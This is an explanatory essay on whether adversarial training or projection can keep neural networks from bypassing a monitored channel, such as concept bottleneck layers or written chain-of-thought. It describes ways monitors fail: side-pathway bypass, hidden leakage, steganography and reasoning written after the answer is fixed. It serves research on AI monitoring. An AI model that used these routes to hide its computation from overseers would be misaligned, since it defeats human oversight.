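# Can Training Stop a Model from Routing Computation Around a Monitored Channel?

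## Monitored channels, side pathways and what it means to remove information

A neural network turns an input, such as an x-ray or a paragraph of text, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. This list is a representation of the input, a compressed version that keeps what the later layers need for the task. People usually can't interpret these numbers. For example, a radiologist looking inside an ordinary network for grading knee x-rays would find thousands of numbers and no entry for "bone spur".

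Some networks have a monitored channel, a part of their computation that people or tools can inspect. Engineers may build it in as a layer of named concepts, or it may come with the way a system works, as with the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Most of these networks also have a side pathway, which is any route from input to output that does not pass through the monitored channel. Bypass occurs when a network uses a side pathway for computation that the channel was meant to show, so someone who watches only the channel will miss that computation.

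Two kinds of technique could prevent bypass by removing information from the side pathway. Adversarial training trains the network to hide the information from a second network that learns to detect it. Projection deletes the directions in a representation that carry the information. Fairness researchers have used both to try to stop decisions from depending on protected attributes such as race or gender. Whether they can prevent bypass of a monitor depends on what "removing information" means, and the phrase has at least two meanings.

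### Named concepts

The clearest example of a monitored channel is the concept bottleneck model, an older idea that *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) adapted to modern networks. One part of the model, g, maps the input x to a short list of human-named concepts, and another part, f, computes the output from those concepts alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). To convert an existing network, an engineer resizes one layer to have one neuron per concept, then adds a training penalty that applies when those neurons disagree with human annotations.

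Koh and colleagues tried this on knee x-rays, grading arthritis from ten clinical variables such as joint-space narrowing and bone spurs, and on bird photographs, identifying one of 200 species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The design lets a person intervene by setting a value in the channel by hand to see whether the output changes accordingly. If a radiologist realises that a "bone spur" is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite that value and the network recomputes the grade.

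The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. The version that learned both steps together had an average error of 0.418 on the grading scale, against 0.441 for a standard network. On the birds, the bottleneck was less accurate, getting 19.9% of species wrong against 17.5% for a standard network. Gaps like this arise because a list of concepts rarely covers everything the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of classifying reptiles with a concept list that lacks "scales".

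Builders often respond by adding a side pathway. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that a wide range of these designs share one template: a concept predictor, a side-channel predictor, and a final predictor that reads both. In symbols,

y = f(c, r)

where c is the content of the monitored channel, r is the content of the side pathway and y is the output. A pure concept bottleneck model is the special case with no r. Papers variously call r a residual, a sidepath or a set of unsupervised concepts. Koh and colleagues had already noticed the trouble it causes: with a second route from input to output, nobody can intervene on one concept in isolation.

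### Written reasoning

A chain of thought is the text that a language model produces on the way to its answer. It plays a similar role to the concept layer, though nobody designed it as a bottleneck. It carries real computation because of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information moves up through a fixed number of layers, and only the token just written returns from the top layer to the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. They distinguish this necessity from a mere propensity to think out loud when a task does not require it, and a monitor cannot rely much on the propensity alone.

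*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of elementary operations, such as single additions and multiplications, that a model can run between one readable step and the next. The upper bound for the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters, is 11,662 operations. In a standard transformer, this depth grows with the number of layers and only logarithmically with the length of the text. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token, it grows in direct proportion to the length of the text, so the network can do far more computation without any of it being readable.

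This count depends on which text qualifies as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) accepts a step if the model learned to produce it by imitating human-understandable material, if its outputs stay within that vocabulary, and if nobody has altered the model to treat the tokens as an encoding of some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not disqualify the text, even where it makes the text illegible in practice. The measure therefore bounds how much computation could happen outside the text, but does not establish whether the text is accurate. By this sort of count, opaque serial depth has been fairly stable. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

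The template y = f(c, r) fits here too. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) draw the structure as a prompt that leads to a chain of thought, followed by an output that depends on both. So c is the written reasoning, and r is everything else available when the model produces its answer, including the prompt and the activations computed from it. Because the prompt reaches the output directly, the chain of thought is not a strict bottleneck in any language model of this kind.

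### Three ways for the channel to fail

Bypass is the most direct failure. Debot and Marra describe a limiting case in which a single side neuron encodes the answer and a simple linear layer reads it off. The last layer is fully interpretable, but the concepts contribute nothing to the answer. The equivalent failure in a language model is a chain of thought that looks benign while the reasoning that matters happens in the activations. Korbak and colleagues list this among the limits of monitoring.

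Bottleneck leakage is information carried inside the monitored channel beyond what its labels describe. Suppose a neuron outputs the probability that a bird has black wings. Values of 0.83 and 0.87 mean much the same to a reader, but the next layer can treat them differently, and the later decimals can encode almost anything. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each component to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, one component could encode the whole input and still satisfy the objective. Researchers have since measured leakage in trained models. Closing the side pathway doesn't stop leakage, because the information travels through the monitored channel itself. The equivalent in written reasoning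 is steganography, in which words carry a hidden second meaning, although Anwar and colleagues judge that current language models have limited capacity for it.

The remaining failure is a matter of timing. The network may finish the computation before it reaches the channel, and then fill the channel with something that fits the result. This can happen even with no side pathway at all. In the bird experiment, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, to clean up noisy annotations. A network could therefore recognise a crow first and then produce the standard list of crow attributes. The concepts would be accurate, the output would depend on them entirely, and they would still show nothing about how the network identified the bird. (Nobody has shown that it does this. The labels simply leave room for it.)

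Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide direct evidence from language models in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They gave five small models yes-or-no tasks, recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began, and tried to predict the final answer from them. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, the predictions scored above 0.98 for every model. On logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. The researchers then shifted the activations along the predictive direction they had found, which often flipped the answer. Sometimes the written reasoning also changed to support the new answer. In one case, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

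The reasoning text can still change a model's early answer, though. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions they tested.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They compared how quickly the final answer becomes predictable from activations with how quickly it becomes predictable from the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on a test that mostly requires recall and by only 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227. These results roughly match the necessity argument's prediction that a model works through a task in the text when the task needs many steps. They are less reassuring if some harmful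 actions are easy, a question Korbak and colleagues leave open.

### Testing for information

Cox and colleagues used a probe, a classifier trained on a network's internal representation to test what can be predicted from it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a probe shows whether a representation contains some information, but not whether the model uses it.

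An adversary is also a classifier, but it trains alongside the network, and the network's training rewards representations that defeat it. An attacker is a new classifier, trained after the network is frozen to check what the adversary missed. Because the network is already frozen, it can't adapt to the attacker as it can to the particular adversary it trained with.

The goal of removal is guardedness. A representation guards a concept if no classifier from a stated family predicts the concept better than a constant guess that ignores the representation. For linear classifiers, *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) uses a baseline classifier that relies only on the overall label proportions. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on concept erasure (changing a representation so that a named concept can't be predicted from it), proves that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class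 has the same mean representation.

Whether a representation counts as guarded under this definition depends on the family of predictors. Take a representation that is a single number, always 0 for one class and either −1 or +1, with equal chance, for the other. Both classes average 0, so the representation is linearly guarded, but squaring the number reveals the class every time. *LEACE* also defines "better" by convex losses such as cross-entropy, which penalise misplaced confidence, rather than by accuracy. If the classes are equally common, a linear rule with a cut-off at one half would classify 75% of cases correctly, so a linear rule can be more accurate than guessing even when the representation is linearly guarded.

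Mutual information drops the reference to a family. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, define it through entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable, which for a fair coin is one bit. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains once X is known:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The mutual information between X and Y is zero only when they are independent, so that no classifier can predict one from the other. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is how much information X adds about Y once Z is known.

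The same notation shows the difference between two definitions of leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the information that the network's concept values add about the correct answer once the true concepts are known. Almudévar and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a component leaks if it adds information about any aspect of the input once its own concept is known.

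### Erasing a concept and securing a monitor

Write C, R and Y for the monitored channel, the side pathway and the output, now as random quantities that vary from input to input. Concept erasure, applied to the side pathway, aims at

I(C;R) = 0

which means that nobody can learn anything about the named concepts from R. A monitor needs something else:

I(Y;R|C) = 0

which means that for someone who has already read the channel, R adds nothing about the output. The two conditions look alike, and it is tempting to treat the first as a way of getting the second. A very small example shows that it is not.

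Let A and B be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. People have labelled only A, and the monitored channel C shows it correctly, so C = A. The output Y is A AND B, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. The side pathway R carries the other bit, so R = B.

| A (monitored) | B (carried by R) | Y | What a reader of A can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Y is 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Y is 0 |
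| 1 | 0 | 0 | Y could be either, with equal chance |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Y could be either, with equal chance |

Since A and B are independent, R carries 0 bits about A, and the erasure condition holds exactly. The monitor's condition concerns what R adds about the output once A is known. R adds nothing when A = 0, because the output is certain, and one bit when A = 1, because the output equals B. The average is 0.5 bit. This matches published figures for the AND gate. Timme and colleagues give 0.811 bit as the total information that both inputs carry about the output and 0.311 bit for either input alone, a difference of 0.5 bit. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) gives the same total.

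None of the removal methods would detect this side pathway. *LEACE* would leave R unchanged, because B has the same average whether A is 0 or 1. An adversary trained to predict A from R would do no better than chance, so it would put no pressure on the network to change. An attacker trying to recover A from R would also fail, however powerful. All three results would be correct, yet half the time a person watching A could not tell what the network was about to output.

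Erasure removes only information that someone has named and labelled. An engineer with labels for B could erase B too, but the network's best remaining rule would then be right 75% of the time, no better than always answering 0. The engineer would first have to know that B exists and matters. Builders of real networks add a side pathway because their list of concepts is incomplete, so they most want it to carry the information they haven't named.

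The erasure condition can also fail when the monitor's condition holds. Suppose Y = A and R holds a second copy of A. Anyone who reads A already knows the output, so the monitor's condition holds, but the copy makes the erasure condition fail by a full bit. Intervening on the channel may still fail, because if the final step takes A from the copy, overwriting the monitored value does not change the output. Erasing duplicates is therefore useful even when the monitor's condition holds.

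If both conditions hold at once, R carries no information about the concepts or the output, singly or together, and the network could do without it. This is a strict requirement, because any side pathway that improves accuracy beyond what the concepts allow must break the monitor's condition to some degree. A language model could hardly meet that condition exactly, since its output depends on many details of the prompt that no chain of thought repeats. A workable version narrows Y to the property being monitored, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests, as Anwar and colleagues do in their analysis. They also prove that a chain of thought can help a monitor only if it carries some information about the output beyond what the prompt provides, and that this is not sufficient, since the information may concern aspects of the output unrelated to the property.

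### Where the disagreement lies

There are four views on what to do about a side pathway. The first is that removal works, whether through adversarial training or projection, if people do it carefully and state what they have removed. The second, which grew out of fairness research, is that removal is hard to trust, because new attackers have repeatedly recovered protected attributes from representations that had passed their tests. The third, more radical view is that people should close the side pathway by design and accept the loss of accuracy. The fourth is that they should keep the side pathway and measure how much the output depends on it.

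They differ on what passing a removal test rules out, whether the model uses information that can be recovered from a representation, and whether the monitored channel stays informative once training puts pressure on it.

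## The case for adversarial training

If the best possible adversary cannot predict a concept from a representation, no component that reads only that representation can act on the concept. A component that did would be a detector for the concept, and an adversary could have copied it. This is the strongest argument for adversarial training because it applies to every such component, including those not yet built.

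In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) make the argument precise for fairness. They imagine a data owner who sells representations of people to vendors, who then train classifiers on them. One vendor cares only about accuracy and another wants to discriminate. The owner can't control what either vendor builds, but can train an adversary to predict each person's group from the representation. The adversary's score is the sum of the shares of each group that it identifies correctly, minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. Madras and colleagues prove that the best adversary's score is at least as large as the gap between the two groups' approval rates under any yes-or-no classifier that reads the representation.

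The proof uses the classifier itself as an adversary. Suppose a lender's classifier approves 70% of the first group and 40% of the second, a gap of 0.30. An adversary that guesses "first group" for everyone approved and "second group" for everyone rejected is right about 70% of the first group and 60% of the second, so it scores 0.70 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.30. The best adversary does at least as well. Removing group information therefore gives a useful guarantee even when the removal is imperfect. If the best adversary scores only 0.05, no classifier built on the representation can have a gap above 0.05.

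With a monitored channel, the adversary reads the side pathway R and predicts the named concept C. The guarantee is weaker here because the theorem covers only components that read R alone, while the network's final step reads both R and the channel. A perfect result therefore gives the erasure condition, I(C;R) = 0, but not the monitor's condition. This is still useful because it rules out the duplicate copies of C that can defeat an intervention.

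### The objective and the gradient reversal layer

The standard method comes from domain adaptation, where engineers train a network on labelled data from one source, such as synthetic images, and use it on unlabelled data from another, such as real photographs. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted a representation that looks the same for both sources. Their design has a feature extractor that produces the representation, a label predictor that computes the answer from it, and an adversary that predicts which source the input came from. The three networks train on one objective:

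min (extractor, predictor) max (adversary) of L_task − λ L_adv

Each L is a loss, a number that grows as a classifier's predictions get worse. The adversary maximises the expression by making its own loss small. The extractor and the predictor minimise it, and the extractor does so by keeping the task loss low and the adversary's loss high. The constant λ sets how much task accuracy to give up for removal.

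Ordinary training software only minimises a loss. It uses backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to find the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. Ganin and Lempitsky made the min-max objective work in this software by placing a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the adversary.

1. The extractor computes the representation. The label predictor reads it directly, and the adversary reads it through the reversal layer, which passes it on unchanged.
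2. The software computes both losses.
3. Going backwards, the adversary's weights receive their normal gradient, so the adversary gets better at detection.
4. At the reversal layer, the software multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before passing it further back.
5. The extractor adds this reversed gradient to the normal one from the label predictor, and updates its parameters θ with learning rate μ:

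θ ← θ − μ (∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ)

For example, suppose the adversary's loss has a gradient of −0.3 with respect to one activation, so raising that activation would lower the loss. Ordinary training would raise the activation and make the source easier to detect. With λ = 1, the reversal layer passes back +0.3, and the extractor lowers the activation instead. No function can return its input unchanged and have a slope of −λ, so Ganin and Lempitsky call the layer a "pseudo-function". It has no trainable parameters, and engineers can discard it along with the adversary once training ends.

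### History: from domains to protected attributes

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trace the idea of training against a predictor to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The idea became popular through *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), in which one network generates data and another is trained to distinguish that data from real data.

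Edwards and Storkey applied the method from domain adaptation to fairness by hiding a sensitive attribute instead of the source of the data. They predicted income from census records while hiding gender, and hospital readmission while hiding race. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, extended the method to attributes with many values, and used it for translation and for recognising faces under different lighting. Their classifier was 74.4% accurate on credit data and 84.4% accurate on income data, better than two earlier fairness methods. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the hidden attribute from the finished representation, and it was about as accurate as always guessing the most common value. Logistic regression is linear, so this was a weaker test than their own adversary, which was a three-layer network.

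### Why the ideal solution is independence

In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) wanted particle physics classifiers whose outputs would not depend on uncertain details of the experiment. Their proof and a similar one by Xie and colleagues both have two steps.

First, hold the extractor fixed and train the adversary until it can't improve. With the usual logarithmic loss, the best adversary outputs the true probability of each concept value given the representation, and its average loss equals the remaining uncertainty, H(C|R). Second, let the extractor raise that loss as far as possible. Knowing R can't increase the average uncertainty about C, so the loss can never exceed H(C), and it reaches H(C) exactly when the two are independent:

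I(C;R) = H(C) − H(C|R) = 0

For a concept with two equally likely values, the best adversary can then only answer fifty-fifty every time.

The task can move the solution away from this point. Xie and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the "win-win" case, the hidden attribute is irrelevant to the task, as lighting is to identifying a person. In the competing case, the attribute helps prediction, as age or gender can in biased data. No network can then be both as accurate as possible and fully independent of the attribute, and λ sets the balance between the two.

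A monitored channel should reduce this conflict. A fairness model has to discard the attribute entirely, whereas here the final step can still get the concept from the channel. The model would still lose unlisted information that correlates with the concept. For example, a side pathway that encodes "the next word is probably *goalkeeper*" almost inevitably reveals that the article is about sport.

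### What the proof assumes

The proof requires that the adversary have unlimited capacity, that it be trained to its optimum at every step, and that the process reach equilibrium. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly.

Capacity is probably the easiest requirement to defend. Edwards and Storkey's version of the fairness bound requires only that the adversary's family of functions include the downstream classifier. Ganin and Lempitsky similarly ask for an adversary rich enough to represent the disagreement between any two label predictors, and suggest building one from two copies of the predictor with extra layers. An engineer who knows what will read the representation can therefore match the adversary to it, but this gives no protection against a stronger reader. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a strong adversary may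 still uncover bias that a weak one missed.

Training the adversary to its optimum at every step is much harder. Goodfellow and colleagues judged it computationally prohibitive and expected it to cause overfitting on finite data, so they alternated single steps for the two networks. Edwards and Storkey also call it unrealistic, and Louppe and colleagues note that nobody had proved convergence for an adversary that takes a finite number of steps. In the proof, the strongest possible adversary is best, but Edwards and Storkey found that an adversary that is too competent leaves the extractor with weak gradients to learn from. Pausing the adversary whenever its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90% sometimes improved their results.

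Even with a good adversary, training may never converge. Suppose one player chooses x to minimise the product xy while the other chooses y to maximise it. If both follow their gradients in simultaneous steps, they spiral away from the solution, x = y = 0, whatever the step size. *Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) analyses the easier case where a stable equilibrium exists nearby. It proves that gradient descent with a reversal layer can still lose its guarantee of convergence unless the learning rate stays below a bound. It proposes using a Runge–Kutta optimiser instead, which evaluates the gradient several times per step. This improved accuracy on the new domain by up to 3.5% in less than half the training iterations. However, the optimiser converges only to a local equilibrium, where no small change helps any of the networks, and the independence proof requires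 the global optimum.

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, concluded that the adversary is unnecessary and sometimes counter-productive. They optimise a single information-theoretic objective directly, and report results as good as or better than those of adversarial methods. Their objection is to adversarial training as a tool, and it is compatible with the view that careful removal of information works.

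### An adversary inside a language model

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applies adversarial training directly to bypass. Its design, CB-LLM, adds a monitored channel to a pretrained language model. In the text-generating version, the model's internal representation feeds two parallel layers. The concept layer has one neuron for each named concept, such as "sport". The unsupervised layer, whose neurons have no assigned meaning, is needed because a handful of concepts can't determine the next word. A final linear layer uses both to score each token in the vocabulary. Sun and colleagues worried that this final layer would rely too heavily on the unsupervised neurons, leaving the concept neurons irrelevant to the text.

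Their answer was to train a linear classifier to read the concepts from the unsupervised layer, while training that layer to make the classifier's predictions uniform. The full loss has five terms (with the symbols for the last one changed here to avoid a clash):

L = L_c + L_t + L_d + L_e + κΩ(W)

- L_c, the concept loss, trains the concept layer to match the concept labels.
- L_t, the token loss, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token.
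- L_d, the detection loss, trains the linear classifier to predict the concept from the unsupervised layer.
- L_e, the negative-entropy loss, trains the unsupervised layer to make that classifier uncertain. With four concepts, it falls from 0 when the classifier is sure of its answer to about −1.39 when it gives each concept 25%.
- κΩ(W) penalises large or numerous weights between the concept neurons and the tokens.

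The negative-entropy term differs slightly from gradient reversal because it rewards making the adversary uncertain rather than raising its loss. An adversary that is confidently wrong has a very high loss, but swapping its answers would recover the concept.

Sun and colleagues trained the system on Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using four text datasets, with each dataset's categories as the concepts. To measure steerability, they set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt, and checked with a separate classifier whether the text belonged to the chosen category. They also measured perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text (lower is more fluent). The chance column below gives the average score expected if the intervention had no effect.

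| Dataset | Concepts | Chance | Steerability without adversary | Steerability with adversary | Perplexity without | Perplexity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 59.19 | 116.22 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 12.39 | 13.03 |
| AGnews (news) | 4 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 17.93 | 18.25 |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia entries) | 14 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 35.13 | 37.59 |

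The adversary made a large difference on every dataset. It barely reduced fluency on three of them, but on SST2 perplexity nearly doubled. Sun and colleagues consider this tolerable because text that lacks fluency can have a perplexity of around 500.

The most telling result is that adversarial training barely changed the accuracy of the concept neurons. On DBpedia, the concept layer identified a text's category 99.3% of the time without the adversary and 99.2% with it. Yet without the adversary, the model's output followed this monitored channel in only 21% of the steering trials. Checking only the channel's accuracy would have shown almost no difference between the two models.

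### How far the steering scores go

The ablation is good causal evidence that the adversarial step makes the output respond to the concept neurons, because the text changed when the researchers changed those neurons. It is much weaker evidence that the unsupervised layer has lost the concepts.

Setting a neuron to 100 and competing neurons to 0 shows that the channel can control the text, but not how much it influences the text at ordinary values. With no prompt, the side pathway also starts without a topic that could conflict with the steered one. A harder test would give the model a business story and then force the "sport" neuron. Sun and colleagues came closest to this with a chatbot trained to detect harmful requests and to answer benignly or toxically on command. Steering it succeeded 91% of the time in a setting with real user queries. They report no version of the chatbot trained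 without the adversary, so the adversary's contribution is unknown. The same is true of their tests on two other models, Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B, where steerability ranged from 0.62 to 0.93.

The adversary was also linear, so at best it could achieve linear guardedness. This limitation matters less because the final layer is linear too. With equal class averages, the unsupervised layer would contribute equally, on average, to the score of a word like "goalkeeper" in sport and business articles. Any systematic preference for sporting words would have to come through the concept layer, which would explain the better steering. A nonlinear classifier might still recover the topic from the unsupervised layer.

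It is unknown whether the adversary achieved even this much, because Sun and colleagues report neither its final accuracy nor any attempt to train a new attacker, linear or nonlinear, on the finished unsupervised layer. The layer could defeat the classifier without losing the concept by shrinking the activations that carry it until the classifier's output was nearly uniform, while the final layer used larger weights to compensate. A new classifier with larger weights would then recover the concept. The training classifier can also grow its weights, so this may not happen. Training a new attacker would take little compute, and the check matters because Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, recovered attributes with new attackers after their adversary's accuracy had fallen to chance.

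In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) class CB-LLM as a hybrid concept bottleneck model and judge that models with side channels trade some of the match between explanation and computation for capability. There are also ways to keep the two pathways apart without an adversary. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier family of generative models with a loss that pushes the unknown part of the representation to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the known concepts.

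Madsen and colleagues' own model, Steerling-8B, uses a library of more than 33,000 concepts, while the CB-LLM ablation used at most 14. A longer list lets the monitored channel cover more of what the model does, but it also makes independence a much stricter requirement. A side pathway that revealed nothing about any of 33,000 concepts would probably have little left to contribute to predicting the next word. To keep the pathway useful, an engineer would have to remove only some of the information about these concepts, or choose which concepts matter enough to remove.

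## The case for projection

In its linear form, projection removes all the information about a concept that a linear classifier could use, but it may leave the rest. Supporters of projection think that knowing exactly what was removed is worth more than seeing an adversary fail to find the concept. Such a failure shows only that one classifier, trained for a limited time while the representation kept changing, didn't find it. A proof of linear guardedness covers every possible linear classifier.

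*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton et al., 2022) compared the two approaches on short online biographies. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to predict each person's profession, and tried to hide gender. With gradient reversal, the adversary's accuracy fell almost to chance during training, yet new classifiers recovered gender from the finished representation about 99% of the time. The researchers then deleted a single direction from the representation of a version fine-tuned without an adversary. Gender prediction fell to 54.6%, against 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Profession accuracy stayed at 85.1%, slightly higher than with the adversary. A better-tuned adversary might have removed more gender information, but the researchers could not have detected the failure from the adversary's training accuracy alone.

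### Removing one classifier at a time

A linear classifier with weights w scores a representation x by the dot product w·x, so the score depends only on the component of x along w. Subtracting that component from every representation makes the classifier useless, because every input then gets the same score. The representations that score zero form the nullspace of w, and the subtraction projects x onto it.

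Earlier researchers had chosen the directions by hand, using differences such as the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned them from labelled data instead. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representations.
2. Project every representation onto the nullspace of that classifier's weights.
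3. Train a new classifier on the projected representations, and project again.
4. Stop when no new classifier beats guessing the most common class, and combine all the projections into one matrix.

"Null It Out" tested INLP on GloVe, a set of vectors that represent English words, using thousands of words with a male or female association. A linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. Learning the directions worked much better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten hand-picked directions left it at 80.7%.

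INLP can also make a trained network fairer. The engineer freezes every layer but the last, projects the last layer's input, and retrains that layer. On the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP with 300 classifiers to BERT's representations. They measured the difference between men and women in how often the system recognised a profession correctly, and combined the differences across professions into one score. The score fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

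Some of that lost accuracy was avoidable, because INLP often deletes more than it needs to. A small example shows why. Let a representation have two features, x1 and x2, each with an average of 0. The concept Z is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The features' covariance matrix, and their covariances with Z, are

Σ_XX = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and Σ_XZ = (1, 0)

So each feature has variance 2, their covariance is 1, and only x1 covaries with Z. The best least-squares predictor of Z is (2x1 − x2)/3. The second feature is useless for predicting Z by itself, but it improves the prediction by cancelling some of the variation in x1 that is unrelated to Z.

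If INLP uses this predictor as its classifier, the first round deletes the direction (2, −1). The remaining data lie along the direction (1, 2), and their position on that line still has a covariance of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with Z. A second round deletes that direction too and leaves nothing, although deleting x1 alone would have removed all covariance with Z.

### A game with a restricted opponent

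In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the directions to delete by setting up a game:

min (θ) max (P) of the sum of loss(z, θ·Px)

A linear classifier θ is trained to predict the concept label z, while a projection P is trained to prevent this by deleting at most k directions from the representation. This is adversarial training in which the classifier must be linear and the only allowed change to the representation is a projection, whereas gradient reversal would change the whole network.

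For squared loss, the game has an exact solution, which for a single concept is to delete the direction Σ_XZ. In the example, that means deleting x1. For classification losses, Ravfogel and colleagues found no formula. Gradient methods also struggle here, because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix, so the set of allowed moves isn't convex. Their method, RLACE, gets around this by also allowing all such averages. It then repeats three steps:

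1. Update θ to make the classifier better at predicting the concept.
2. Update P to make the classifier worse.
3. Move P to the nearest matrix in the enlarged set.

On GloVe, RLACE brought a linear classifier almost to chance by deleting one direction, while INLP had not reached chance after deleting 20. The difference was also large for a frozen BERT model on the biographies:

| Method | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
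|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |

For concepts with two classes, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) uses an even simpler method, which removes the direction between the two classes' average representations. On the word vectors, one such projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the representation less.

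### Why equal averages are enough

That method works because, as *LEACE* proves, a representation linearly guards a concept exactly when every class has the same mean.

Suppose first that all classes have the same mean, and take any linear predictor b + Wx and any convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the predictor's average prediction for that class. Because the predictor is linear, this average is its prediction at the class mean, which is the same for every class. The predictor therefore does no better than a constant guess of that shared prediction.

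Now suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess. Then no small change to the weights can improve on that guess, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient for class i is

p_i (E[X] − E[X | Z = i])

where p_i is the share of examples in class i and E denotes an average. This is zero only if the mean of class i equals the overall mean, and the same holds for every class.

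The gradient is also the negative of the covariance between the representation and the label for class i, so zero covariance is another equivalent condition. Any eraser of the form Px + b therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0.

With k classes, Σ_XZ contains at most k − 1 directions, which is why one projection was enough for two classes. When *LEACE* erased 18 part-of-speech tags such as "noun" and "verb" from BERT, it had to remove only 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance.

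### The smallest change that works

Many erasers pass this test. As Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery*, replacing every representation with zero would guard every concept at once, but would also destroy everything else. LEACE, the method that gives the paper its name, is the eraser with the smallest mean squared change:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − E[X])

Here W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. Q is the perpendicular projection onto the directions that covary with the concept after whitening, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. In steps, LEACE does the following:

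1. Subtract the average representation and whiten the result.
2. Keep only the part that lies in the directions that covary with the concept.
3. Reverse the whitening.
4. Subtract this part from the original representation.

For a single concept, the part to subtract is

Σ_XZ × (Σ_XZᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ x) / (Σ_XZᵀ Σ_XX⁻¹ Σ_XZ)

In the example, Σ_XX⁻¹Σ_XZ is (2/3, −1/3). The numerator of the fraction is (2x1 − x2)/3 and the denominator is 2/3, so the fraction equals x1 − x2/2. Subtracting this amount along the direction (1, 0) leaves

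(x1, x2) → (x2/2, x2)

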